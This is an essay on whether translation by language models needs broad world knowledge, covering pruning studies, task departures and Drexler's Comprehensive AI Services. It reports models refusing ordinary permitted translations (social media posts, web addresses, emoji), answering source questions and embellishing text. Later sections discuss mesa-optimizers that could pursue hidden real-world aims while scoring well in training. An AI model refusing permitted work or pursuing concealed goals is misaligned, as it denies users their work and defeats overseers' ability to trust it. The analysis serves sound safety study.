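*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) tested models with 13 to 33 billion parameters after removing some of their individual connections. The models answered some trivia questions only from memory, and others with the answer in the prompt. Some of those prompts gave a false answer, to check that the model was using the prompt and not its memory. Accuracy from memory fell by more than 5% after the removal of over 30% of the connections. When the prompt contained the answer, 50–70% could be removed before accuracy fell that far.

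Translation requires both using the source text in the prompt and recalling facts that often aren't there. Jin and colleagues left translation out of their study because it depends on a lot of background knowledge about languages and the world. A pruned translation model might therefore still use the previous sentence to choose a German pronoun when it can no longer recall the Italian title of *The Catcher in the Rye*.

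von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about facts. After they removed half of the parameters from Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests, 68% on multilingual and cultural tests and 40% on reasoning.

These figures overstate how much knowledge the models kept, because the tests are multiple-choice and even a model that knows nothing gets some answers right. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam with four options per question, Llama's score fell from 61% to 41%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. It kept slightly more of that advantage on a multilingual version of the exam, and a test of social bias accounts for much of its low multilingual average. Qwen 2.5 7B's performance held up slightly better on the English exam than on the multilingual one. The results do not establish the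 order in which facts and languages disappear.

A translator has to produce a name without seeing a list of options. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) finds that a pruned model can still pick the right answer from a list when it can no longer write it unprompted. That would help explain why knowledge seems to survive so well in *UniComp*. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports similar results from the LLM-KICK benchmark, where pruning only 25–30% of a model considerably damaged its performance on knowledge-intensive tasks, even though it still predicted ordinary text about as well as before. Models lost over 97% of their accuracy on a test of factual questions after one kind of pruning.

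Jin's 30% and Martin's 50% come from studies that used different models and removed different things, so comparing them can't establish that models lose facts before they lose the ability to translate, though that may well be true. A direct test would be to give the half-size version of GPT-OSS-20B a set of trivia questions and the hard names from the *Catcher in the Rye* test. If it failed both but still translated ordinary text well, that would be strong evidence that the ability to translate such text can be separated from general knowledge. If it passed both, the researchers would have removed many parameters but little of the relevant knowledge.

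### Meaning that several languages share

Another approach is to look inside a model for signs that it represents meaning separately from any one language. Google researchers found some in 2016, when they trained a single neural network to translate between several languages. A marker at the start of each source sentence told the network which language to produce. After training on Portuguese into English and English into Spanish, the network could also translate Portuguese directly into Spanish, though less well than by going through English. The researchers then plotted how a similar network represented sentences in English, Japanese and Korean. Sentences with the same meaning tended to be close together, even when they were in different languages.

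In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied a general model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method called circuit tracing. The method uses a simplified copy of the model, made of parts that are easier to interpret, to trace which parts influence which. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Parts that represented smallness, opposites and largeness were active in all three languages, while other parts produced a word in the right language. When the researchers replaced the signal for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language.

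The expert-pruning studies are consistent with this picture of shared processing in the middle of a network and language-specific processing at its ends. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite an experiment in which other researchers switched off the experts that only one language used. This damaged mainly that language when done in early or late layers, and had almost no effect in the middle layers.

But a representation that several languages share may still contain world knowledge. If a model represents "inkstand" and the German *Tintenfass* in the same way, that representation might include the object's usual size, which is what a translator needs for Bar-Hillel's sentences. Removing that fact could then damage the word's meaning too. The Anthropic experiment can't settle this, because it used a simplified copy of the model and a few short prompts, none of which were translation requests. A better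 experiment would suppress what a model has learned about the size of inkstands, then check whether it still translates other sentences about them correctly.

*Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) finds that models that translate well also tend to do well on other tests in the same languages. The typical correlation is 0.92 for an exam in African languages and 0.83 for reading comprehension. This is evidence against a sharp division between translation and other abilities, but it doesn't show that translation depends on factual knowledge, because a model that is weak in Yoruba will do badly at both translating Yoruba and answering history questions in it, however well it answers history questions in English.

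### Little knowledge needed, or knowledge inherited?

Hy-MT3-30B's tie with Qwen3.8-Max on real-world texts could mean that most translation needs little knowledge. It could also mean that the smaller model has plenty of knowledge, which it got from general training or from another model.

Some evidence supports the idea that translation requires little knowledge. In the Portuguese study, translators rarely needed facts from outside the document, beyond what any reader would know. Knowing more rare facts will not help much with most sentences, which helps explain why the largest models have little advantage on ordinary text.

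But Hy-MT3-30B isn't ignorant. Its 88.93 on HardMTBench is far above Microsoft Translator's 71.13. In Tencent's tests, every model that scores above 90 on texts from real use also scores at least 88.9 on HardMTBench. If ordinary translation needed hardly any knowledge, one might expect at least one specialist to do very well on the first test and badly on the second. (The pattern doesn't prove that ordinary translation needs the knowledge either, since better training could improve both scores.)

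*Hy-MT3* doesn't describe how Tencent trained the model, so it is unclear where the model's knowledge came from. Martin and colleagues mention that an earlier Tencent translation model was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens of material for translation. A model could learn many facts from that much text even if it was taught only to translate. The origin is clear for the Tower+ models, because Unbabel built them from Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, which had already learned from general text.

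The last two rows of the expert-pruning table allow a rough comparison between TranslateGemma-4B, which comes from a general model, and NLLB-200, which Meta trained as a translator from the start. The two are similar in size, but TranslateGemma leads by 0.027 on FLORES and by 0.068 on WMT24++, where the texts are longer and more varied. General training probably explains part of that lead, but it may not explain all of it, because NLLB-200 is also several years older, has fewer parameters, covers 200 languages and works best on single sentences.

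Inheritance seems the better explanation for why today's small specialists are so good, and they can keep up with much larger models on ordinary text because hard facts are rare in it. The evidence suggests that a translation model can do without many of a general model's abilities, and probably without some of its knowledge. But it doesn't include a model that translates at the current standard and has been shown to know little about the world.

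Developers could still move some of the knowledge out of the model. A database helped GPT-4o with difficult names, and Jin and colleagues found that models can still use facts in the prompt when pruned well beyond the point where they start to lose facts learned in training. A small translation model with access to an encyclopedia might therefore do well on texts that it could not translate alone, though it would still need enough knowledge to recognise what to look up.

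## Does a translation system with broad knowledge stay within its task?

A model that knows enough to translate *shangshu* could also explain the title, correct the author's dates or answer a question about Ming government. Being able to do these things doesn't mean it will do them when someone asks for a translation. A teacher who asks for a history exam to be translated into French, for example, doesn't want the model to fill in the answers.

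An older neural translator given "What is the capital of Australia?" writes a question in French. The French may be bad, but the system can only translate the question, not answer it, because its training never paired questions with answers.

A general language model has learned from many questions followed by answers, and it receives the request and the source text together. It therefore has to infer from the prompt that a question in the source text should be translated rather than answered. It also has to infer that an unfinished sentence should stay unfinished, and that an order in a letter is meant for the letter's recipient.

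### Answering the text

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, tested this inference with texts that look like requests. They asked six models to translate English maths problems, requests for computer code, multiple-choice questions, and passages that end in a question. The prompt labelled the instruction and the text separately. GPT-4o checked each output with yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was in French and whether it was still a multiple-choice question with all its options. The table shows the percentage of the 100 texts of each kind that each model translated as asked.

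| Model | Maths problem | Request for code | Reasoning question | Question about stereotypes | Passage and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 35 | 28 | 9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 82 | 70 | 44 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89 | 81 | 89 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87 | 79 | 40 | 8 | 41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 83 | 72 | 47 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 77 | 72 | 26 | 7 |

GPT-4o succeeded on nearly all the maths problems but only 7% of the passages. Hwang and colleagues read the failures on passages and found that most were attempts to answer the question at the end. GPT-4o did worse on longer passages, succeeding on 31% of those averaging 362 tokens and 2% of those averaging about 3,000, perhaps because the instruction was so far from the question. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, did best on passages, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily stay closer to its task.

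The test counts a translation that drops one of the options as a failure, so some of the low scores may reflect careless translation. All six models are also more than two years old, so the percentages don't show how current models would perform. Researchers still worry about the problem, and the WMT26 programme listed by Machine Translate includes "I'm Sorry, I Can't Translate That", a challenge set on refusal, overgeneration and invented content. A model can also mistake text inside a document for instructions addressed to it, and one of the WMT24 test suites that Kocmi and colleagues describe covers this problem.

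### Refusals and comments

Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, examined the outputs of eight general models asked to translate the WMT24 texts into eight languages. Refusing to translate was the most common departure from the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly refused texts that it treated as harmful or under copyright, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large tended to refuse things that aren't ordinary language, such as web addresses, emoji and code. Social media posts accounted for 68% of refusals and news for 3%. Part of this gap arose because the test contained more posts than news (53% and 15% of the English segments), but posts were still over-represented among the refusals and news under-represented.

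Some models also added comments. In 83% of these cases, the model offered several translations, usually with a note on when each would fit. This typically happened when the text was short and gave too little context. For instance, a French translator might well give both the *tu* and the *vous* version of "Are you coming?" and explain the difference. This departs from the required format and may serve the user better than a guess, but it doesn't help a program that pastes the output straight into a web page.

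Refusals and comments like these also distort rankings. Gemini 1.5 Pro was in the top group for two of the eight languages when all the texts were scored with an automatic measure. After Briakou and colleagues removed the texts on which any model had refused or commented, fewer than 13% of the total, it was in the top group for six. GPT-4 and Aya 23 hardly ever did either, so a general model doesn't have to behave this way.

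Similar problems appeared in the WMT24 test suites. One suite consisted of Reddit posts full of misspellings and abbreviations. According to Kocmi and colleagues, language models produced some of the best translations of these posts but sometimes refused to translate or added usage notes. On another suite, with more than 11,500 items, some language models returned very wordy output or none at all.

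Translation systems that refuse to translate offensive text are a particular problem for content moderators, who need to know what an offensive post says. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, looks at moderation in languages that lack good tools for detecting abuse. One solution is to translate posts into English and run an English detector on the result. If the translator refuses the worst posts, the detector never receives them. A softened translation, with a mild word in place of a slur, could be worse, because it looks complete and gives nobody a reason to check it. The study counted refusals but not softened translations.

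### Additions and omissions

Models built for translation also depart from the source text. *Hy-MT3* compares the errors that Tencent's 30-billion-parameter translation model and its predecessor, Hy-MT2, made on 5,000 texts from real use. LLM judges marked the errors, and one text can contain several kinds.

| Share of texts with at least one error of this kind | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 56.0% | 31.8% |
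| Wrong terminology | 28.3% | 17.9% |
| Omission or addition | 21.2% | 5.5% |
| Failure to follow an instruction | 16.5% | 9.8% |

Tencent's team attributes the fall in instruction errors mainly to two changes. The new model no longer completes or extends the source text on its own, and it preserves formats and tags better. Completing a text is what one would expect from a network that has learned to predict what comes next. If a source breaks off at "The meeting will begin at", a plausible time is a good prediction, but it doesn't belong in the translation.

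Other changes are subtler. An English advertisement described a "powerful pairing" of creatine and magnesium, and Hy-MT2's Chinese version gave the creatine "outstanding efficacy" and combined the two "perfectly". Such advertisements probably usually sound like this. An ice hockey headline described a "chippy exhibition victory", meaning a win in a bad-tempered friendly match. Hy-MT2 left out both that the match was bad-tempered and that it was a friendly. A reader who knows only the target language would not notice either change.

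The category combines omissions with additions, so the 5.5% doesn't show how often Hy-MT3 still adds content that isn't in the source. It also isn't always obvious whether a system has followed its instructions. When asked to translate a reference to a scientific article into Chinese, Hy-MT2 translated the authors' names and the journal's title as well as the article's. Hy-MT3 left the names and the journal in English, which Tencent's team considers the better response because it follows the convention for citations. A system therefore has to know what people normally mean by "translate this", which is a kind of world knowledge.

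Older neural systems also invented things, sometimes producing a fluent sentence that had little or nothing to do with the source. Small changes to the source could trigger this, and *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) gives examples such as a stray "it" before "Luxembourg has a long history" and "humams" for "humans". The output was still an attempt at translation, whereas a general model may interpret the source correctly and then do something else with it, such as answer the exam question. The older failure is arguably more dangerous for someone who can't read the source, because an invented sentence looks like a translation, while an answer or a refusal is usually easy to recognise.

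General models also still invent content in this way. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that leading models no longer invented anything on older tests for this problem, but still invented content to a significant extent on a new, harder test.

### A wider task

Departures from the task have also become harder to define because clients now ask for more than a translation. In 2026 WMT gave systems instructions on style, glossaries and file formats, and one team subtitled its paper "Translating the Video, Not the Transcript".

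A participant asked the organisers whether the instructions might substantially change the format or presentation of the source. Kocmi (2026), in *Re: Questions about WMT26 General MT and MT Test Suites*, replied that they would not. The task still tested only translation, and systems that couldn't take instructions could compete as before, though at a disadvantage because ignoring an instruction counted as an error.

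Following these instructions seems to be harder than translating. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) reports that the dedicated model Lumen passed on translation quality 92.0% of the time and on following instructions 83.4%, the same as GPT-5.5. Lumen's pass rate for instructions was above 97% in most language pairs, so a few pairs must account for most of the failures.

Some companies now sell systems that translate in several steps. *DATAmundi Reports Leading Translation Benchmark Results* (Stasimioti, 2026) describes one such product, AIDA Agents. It receives a text from the software that professional translators use and retrieves earlier translations, terminology and style rules. It then translates the text, edits and evaluates the translation, and sends back the finished file. DATAmundi plans to use the same setup of agents for other work, including collecting data and evaluating AI systems.

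Is a system like this still a function from string to string? Instructions alone don't make the description wrong, because a glossary is a string too. The function simply takes more inputs:

target text = f(source text, instructions, glossary)

Extra steps such as UvA-MT's repeated drafts don't change the task, because the client still sends a text and receives a text. Even when the input includes video, the output is only text. Retrieval is a bigger change because the translation then depends on what a database contains that day. If the system searches the web, each query may also pass part of a confidential document to another company.

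The description becomes inaccurate in a way that matters when the system does more than return text. The makers of the game *Honor of Kings* have released tools that insert Hy-MT3's translations into a game's development process. Tencent's team says this takes no additional manual effort. The model still maps text to text, but the whole system changes a product, perhaps without anybody reading the translation first, so small failure rates matter more. In the team's human evaluation, 0.24% of Hy-MT3's outputs were off-target, which normally means in the wrong language, compared with 0.58% for GPT-5.5 and 2.81% for Qwen3.6-35B. At 0.24%, a hypothetical game with 50,000 pieces of text would have 120 off-target translations, and Tencent's team warns that a single one can break the game.

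### Keeping a system to translation

The easiest remedy is a clearer request. Briakou and colleagues found that telling a model to output the translation "and nothing else" worked quite well at preventing added comments. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), which studies translation for a particular audience, uses a similar instruction even when the user also specifies a tone. It also has its LLM judge flag any output that isn't a translation at all.

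Clearer requests work less well when the source text is a question. Hwang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to treat any question or instruction in the input as text and not to solve it. Its success rate rose from 70% to 75% on the reasoning questions but was still only 13% on the passages.

Fine-tuning a model on translations changes its behaviour more thoroughly. In *Translate, then Detect*, Llama 3.1 8B refused fewer posts in every language after such training. Annotators checked a sample of posts that the original model had apparently refused, and the fine-tuned model had translated all of them. However, the sample had as few as ten posts for some languages, and an automatic detector had wrongly flagged some proper translations as refusals. This is strong evidence that refusals became much rarer, but weaker evidence that they disappeared. Developers usually train models to refuse for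 safety reasons, so a company should decide whether there is anything it doesn't want to translate before it fine-tunes the refusals away.

Fine-tuning can also make a model too rigid. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) compared models on social media posts. Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some posts that it treated as offensive. Tower-7B, an older model fine-tuned for translation, didn't refuse, but its translations barely changed when it was prompted for a different style. This problem may be hard to avoid, judging by the title of a WMT26 research paper, which states that general methods for preventing forgetting during fine-tuning do "Not Preserve MT-Specific Instruction Following". Lumen's results show that a specialised model can stay within its task and still follow translation instructions, but its developers trained it specifically to follow them.

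A developer can also leave the model as it is and check what comes out. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) defines a clean translation rate:

clean rate = (N − |E ∪ W|) ÷ N

The clean rate is the share of outputs that contain neither added explanations nor text in the wrong language. If 60 of 1,000 outputs contain explanations, 50 contain text in the wrong language, and 10 are counted in both groups, then 100 are faulty and the clean rate is 90%. Simple programs can detect both faults. They can also compare the length of each output with its source, since a ten-word reply to a 700-word passage is almost certainly not a translation of it.

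*TransClean* (2026) analyses more than 790,000 translations by language models in 22 language pairs and identifies 12 recurring kinds of unwanted material. Such material was relatively easy to detect, but extracting the clean translation remained difficult. If the model offers two versions with a note, for example, a program has to decide which one the client should get. It may be safer to ask the model again, or to pass the text to a person, as METEO did. An addition such as Hy-MT2's "outstanding efficacy" can still pass all these checks, because it is in the right language and about the right length. An LLM judge or a human translator has to compare the translation with the source to catch it.

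Developers can also limit a model by withholding tools. A model with no access to email can't send any, however badly it misreads a letter. This protection depends on how the developer set up the system rather than on how the model behaves, so the developer doesn't need a test to show that it works, as long as the connection really is absent. Withholding tools doesn't prevent refusals, answers or embellishments, because the model needs no tools to produce text.

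It also lowers translation quality, since a database helps a model with difficult names. A developer can avoid most of that loss by supplying the right entries with the request, or by letting the system read a fixed copy of the database. The system can then find the English title of *Il giovane Holden* while still being able to send text only to the client.

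## Does translation show that a narrow AI service can know a great deal and remain safe?

A developer who withholds tools from a translation model limits what it can do with its knowledge. Drexler thinks such a model also need not try to do anything besides translate, however much translation requires it to know. He uses this case to support Comprehensive AI Services, his general proposal about advanced AI.

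### Comprehensive AI Services

When Drexler's report came out in 2019, researchers studying superintelligence typically imagined a single agent that outdoes people at nearly everything and acts to achieve its own goals. An agent with almost any long-term goals has reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from interfering. The argument from translation is about strategic behaviour of this kind.

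Drexler proposes that developers could reach the same level of ability with a large collection of services. In a summary of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The collection is "comprehensive" because one of the services is building new services. If nobody has automated a task yet, a client can ask for a system that does it. Other services do research on AI, so the technology can improve quickly without any system rewriting itself.

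Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, imagines a future Google Translate that knows hundreds of languages and easily handles multilingual puns. It would translate better than any person but would not want anything, not even to become a better translator.

"Safe" here means only that the system does not scheme. Drexler warns in his report that criminals could use AI services, that companies could use them to make addictive products, and that somebody could use them to build a dangerous agent. A translation service can also mistranslate a storm warning.

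### The argument from translation

One way to keep an AI system within limits is to restrict what it knows, for instance by dividing a broad job among components that each know one subject. Drexler accepts that this could help in some cases, but thinks translation is a task that needs broad, integrated knowledge. A component that translates books on the history of chemistry will do better if it can draw on what other components know about both history and chemistry. He therefore relies on a different kind of limit, which is to train the system for one task. His argument comes to this:

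1. To translate any text well, a system needs knowledge with no fixed limit, about psychology, history, engineering and much else.
2. Translation is still a bounded, episodic task. The system receives a text and returns a text, and then the job is over.
3. If developers optimize a system for both quality and efficiency at this task, all of its computation will go into translating.
4. A system that puts all of its computation into a bounded task does not behave strategically.
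5. So a system can have knowledge with no fixed limit and not behave strategically.

Bar-Hillel's point that nobody can list the necessary facts in advance supports the first premise. The third premise also requires efficiency, which is easy to overlook. If developers scored only quality, a system could run unrelated computations without penalty, provided its translations were good. If they also score computing time, those computations lower the system's score.

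The conclusion is only that such a system is possible, which a single example would prove. Readers may also infer that training a system for a bounded task will keep it to that task. This stronger claim depends on what training produces. Drexler writes about "effective optimization", but actual training stops at some system that scores well. That system may not be the most efficient one, and it may contain things the score never measured.

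### When training produces a system that searches

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the designer did all the searching. Training is an optimizer because it searches for good parameters. It often finds a network that just applies a large set of fixed rules, but it might find one that runs its own search. Such a network is a learned optimizer, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer".

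A learned optimizer's objective can differ from the score that developers chose to guide its training, because the two only have to agree on the training examples. Suppose every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that earns a reward for reaching doors may learn to look for red things instead, and nobody will notice until it enters a maze with blue doors.

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why varied tasks favour search. Training has a fixed budget of effort, P, and the system must cope with N situations that each need completely different handling. Some of the budget, f(x), can go into learning to search with strength x. The rest goes into tuning habits, and the N situations have to share it. The effort that benefits each situation is

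total = (P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

A system that has learned to search can use its full ability in every situation, so x isn't divided by N. A little more search is worth learning as long as it uses less of the budget than N times what it adds. The table uses invented numbers, with a budget of 10,000, of which search uses x².

| Situations (N) | Total with habits only | Best amount of search (x) | Total with search |
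|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

With ten situations, learning to search is hardly worth the trouble. With 1,000, the best plan is to spend the whole budget on it.

Limited capacity has a similar effect. A network has room for only so many special rules, and one general procedure may take less space than the rules it replaces. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a list of every turn in a long, complicated maze is longer than a general method for solving mazes, so a strong enough preference for simple solutions could produce a maze solver even if training included only one maze. They expect the effect to be greatest where the details vary enormously but one overall approach always works, as in chess.

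They therefore suggest highly restricting each system's task, and mention a collection of AI services as a way to do this that might stay competitive. But restricting the task helps only if its cases become more alike, and translation includes both Canadian weather forecasts, which mostly repeat old sentences, and novels, which don't. Translation fits the description "the details vary enormously but one overall approach always works" about as well as chess does.

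Bar-Hillel's examples show where a general procedure would be useful. A network could learn separately that "pen" means a playpen when a box is in it, when an inkstand is in it, and so on for every object that anyone might write about. It would need much less storage if it recorded the rough size of each object once, compared the possible readings of each new sentence, and kept the most plausible. Such a network would arguably be a learned optimizer, with plausibility as its internal objective.

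The model probably exaggerates the pressure on translation systems because it assumes that no two situations have anything in common, whereas what a network learns about German word order helps it translate millions of sentences. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N, the number of situations, depends on how one divides up the cases. It is enormous if every sentence counts as a separate situation, and much smaller if every word or construction does. A general procedure can also work without search. METEO's grammar handled sentences its builders had never seen by fitting them to patterns, without scoring alternatives against any objective.

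Pressure for efficiency, which Drexler relies on to keep a system focused, can either discourage or encourage learned optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage them, because a system can learn good habits in advance during training, and a penalty on the length of the system's description to encourage them. A small, fast translation model is under both pressures. Thinking mode and repeated drafts give a model more time and let it refer back to intermediate results, which by this reasoning makes search more likely.

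### A search that ends with the text

If a translation system does search, whether that is dangerous depends on what it searches for. The UvA-MT system searches openly, by producing repeated drafts. Its objective is the LLM judge's verdict, which doesn't cover anything that happens after the client receives the text. A search inside a network could be just as limited.

Its objective might still be slightly wrong. For example, a network might search for the translation that sounds most like an advertisement rather than the one that best matches the source. It would do well on most advertisements and embellish the rest, much as Hy-MT2 did when it credited creatine with "outstanding efficacy". (A simple habit could produce the same phrase, so this isn't evidence that Hy-MT2 searches.) The harm would be a bad translation, which a bilingual reader can catch.

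Hubinger and colleagues worry most about objectives that extend to the real world. If developers score each translation by itself, such an objective brings no advantage, because nothing that happens later affects the score. But the scoring may not penalize such an objective either. They describe a system that does well in training only because this serves some other aim, and a translator of that kind would earn full marks.

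There is still a reason to doubt that training a translator would produce a system with an aim beyond the current text. The system would also have to work out how good translations serve that aim, and neither the aim nor this reasoning would make any translation better. They would use up scarce capacity and time in a small dedicated model, but the amount might be too small to matter in a very large general model, so the reason is weaker there.

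Developers could also extend the objective themselves. If a company scored translated advertisements by how much their readers bought, training would reward embellishment. The input and output would still be text, but the task would no longer be bounded in the way Drexler's argument needs. Drexler similarly argues that optimizing an AI adviser's advice for its results favours manipulating the client's decisions.

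Continuous learning raises a related problem. In a comment under Alexander's *Book Review*, a reader imagines Google training its translation system on new conversations as they happen, so that its output influences the data it learns from next. Another commenter, who was researching the subject for a doctorate, replied that developers have a good deal of control over this and can build systems that are indifferent to their influence on the world, for instance by having them consider only the present case. The commenter still thought there were good reasons to worry that agent-like behaviour could emerge in systems nobody designed as agents, but called this only a hypothetical at that point.

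There is little direct evidence in these debates. Hubinger and colleagues chose theoretical arguments over examples because they expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also explain that testing for a learned optimizer is hard because two systems with identical outputs can work differently inside, researchers have only a limited ability to interpret neural networks, and nobody has a precise general definition of an optimizer. In the discussion under *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), the post's author reports having seen no significant evidence that a plotting agent forms inside a model during real training runs. Both judgements are older than the models that now lead at WMT, and neither is specifically about translation.

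Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles opposites also found a modest kind of planning. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it often had candidate rhyme words active before it began the second line, and then wrote a line that led to one of them. This shows that a language model can work towards something it has not yet written, even something as limited as the last word of a line, though it doesn't prove that the model performs a search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

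### Modelling people who want things

Translation may also encourage learned optimizers because people write the texts being translated. People pursue goals, so a system that predicts what they do or say has to represent goals and ways of achieving them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the system could then use those same representations to pursue goals itself. They add that predicting a person's decision might even require running something like human judgement, including motives for choosing one thing over another. Tasks that don't benefit from modelling people therefore seem less likely to produce learned optimizers.

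Translation does benefit from modelling people. Someone translating Winograd's sentences into French can't choose between *ils* and *elles* without some idea of what councilmen fear, and Drexler himself lists human motivations among the things a good system would need to understand. Hubinger and colleagues point out that modelling people may help with any task whose training data people produced, which includes translating weather bulletins.

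A reasonable reply is that a system can represent a goal without having it. Someone translating a ransom note has to understand that the kidnapper wants money, but this doesn't make the translator want the kidnapper to get it. For a machine, the difference lies in how the representation affects its choices. Suppose a landlord's letter hints that a tenant should move out. A system can use its model of the landlord's goal to find an equally indirect hint in French. If it instead chose the wording most likely to make the tenant leave, it would have adopted the goal itself.

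A tester could look for this difference. The system would translate the landlord's letter and the tenant's angry reply, and bilingual readers would rate how forceful each original and its translation are. A faithful system should keep each letter about as forceful as its original. A system that adopts the goal of whichever writer it is translating would strengthen both letters, but so would one that tends to exaggerate. A system with a preference of its own would strengthen one side's letter and weaken the other's. A single pair of letters could show that pattern by chance, so the tester would need letters from many disputes.

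Part of the disagreement comes from the word "goal". In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures from the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems. Evolved creatures have constant drives tied to a sense of self and an impulse to survive. Boudry adds that language models want only what people have programmed into them, and will sit idle forever if nobody asks them anything. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't answer Hubinger and colleagues, because a system could pursue an aim while working on a request, and nobody programmed the objective inside a learned optimizer.

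The length of a task may matter more than whether it involves people. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that a system that can carry out long tasks will tend to behave as if it wants things. The post accepts that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time, unless a prompt or a surrounding program tries to give them some. If this is right, it gives little reason to worry about a translation service, because translating a letter is a very short task and even translating a novel has a definite end.

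The exception for prompts is important, though. Looking back at his report in 2023, Drexler wrote that language models can play many human characters and could readily act out the worst kinds of agent if prompted to. A model that represents a schemer might therefore need only a slight prompt to write as one. In translation, the source text is part of the prompt. A model that answers an exam question instead of translating it has gone from representing the text to acting on it. This mistake matters more if the system can do more than return text.

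Alexander asks how far thinking can be separated from acting. People constantly decide what to pay attention to, which books to read and whose advice to seek, and a system that does this well might outperform one that doesn't. A translation system that looks up *Il giovane Holden* makes a small decision of this kind. Its decisions stay small as long as it has a fixed encyclopedia and one text to finish, but they would become larger if developers let it search the web, write to the author and choose how long to spend.

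### One general model for many services

All these replies are easiest to defend for a system built to translate. Critics doubted from the start that developers would keep building a separate system for each task. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post whose writer had discussed the ideas with Drexler several times, argues that people use most of the same mental faculties for everything they do. If many services need similar faculties, combining them in one system is more efficient, especially if that system can pick up new tasks without retraining. Shah's summary of Drexler adds that in deep learning, a single system trained on a whole task tends to beat one assembled from parts.

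Four years later, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* turned this into an argument about costs. Its author had pictured Drexler's world as one in which developers train a new model from scratch for each task, and objected that this would be extremely wasteful. Suppose each task costs $1 trillion to automate separately, while a general model costs $999 billion, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion with separate models and $1.009 trillion with a shared one.

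As the critics expected, general models and their descendants have replaced most translation systems that learned only from sentence pairs. Alexander's 2019 observation that Google Translate and the Go program AlphaGo were two different AIs, which no one had reason to combine, looks much less convincing now. But the cost argument also allows for specialists, because shrinking an adapted model lowers its running costs. The 2023 post predicted that this would happen with translation, which it said could be done with far less computation than a chief executive's work. Tencent's small translation models fit that prediction.

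Drexler accepted much of this in his 2023 retrospective. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and now saw one general technology translating, summarising and writing code. He thought this significantly weakened, but didn't defeat, his argument that an agent able to do everything would be too complex to build. He also argued that general ability makes focused services easier to create, because developers can adapt one model to many roles by fine-tuning and prompting. He thought these methods didn't keep models perfectly to their tasks, but did limit how far they strayed.

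The economic objection doesn't refute the conclusion that broad knowledge and a bounded task are compatible. A reader in the discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* suspected that people were merging AI with narrow goals and AI with narrow knowledge into one idea, "narrow AI". Drexler's argument needs only the narrow goals. (The post's author replied that the point had been about the cost of training, and that nobody was accusing Drexler of the confusion.)

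The objection is stronger against the premise that all of the system's computation goes into translating. That premise fits a model such as Hy-MT3 but not GPT-5.5, which OpenAI did not train for translation alone. Alexander wrote that nobody could ask a service that runs presidential campaigns to design a rocket, but anyone who can change a general model's prompt can make that kind of request. Because such a model has many other abilities, its restriction to translation can only come from its instructions, its fine-tuning and its limited access to tools.

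In the 2023 discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, its author maintained that GPT-4 was just a bounded service, exactly what Drexler had been talking about. Another participant answered that OpenAI sold it as a service for business reasons, which revealed little about its underlying nature, and that AI was moving towards agents. Both had a point, since companies now sell general models as translators and also build agents from them, including some that translate.

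In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a more recent essay, Drexler still holds that intelligence is "a resource, not an entity", and that people can direct very capable AI through structured workflows without autonomous agents. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* strongly recommends his work but notes that he says little about when people would want agents anyway, or about the trend towards very large models that only a few companies can afford to build. These gaps matter for the translation argument because, if the same model can serve as a translator or as an agent, showing that the translator is safe doesn't give anyone a reason not to build the agent.

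When many services are built on the same few large models, their mistakes also become more alike. Drexler wants diverse systems to check one another's work, so that adding more of them can improve safety even if no single one is trustworthy. Suppose two programs check translations and each misses 10% of the errors. If they miss errors independently, only 1% get past both. If they are built on the same model and tend to miss the same errors, close to 10% could get past both, and the second check would add almost nothing.

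One participant in the discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* suggested checking one company's model with another's, such as using Google's PaLM 2 to check GPT-4 and vice versa. They also warned that models increasingly learn from text written by other models, so models from different companies could still share faults. Translation models such as Cohere's, which learned largely from machine translations, already face this risk.
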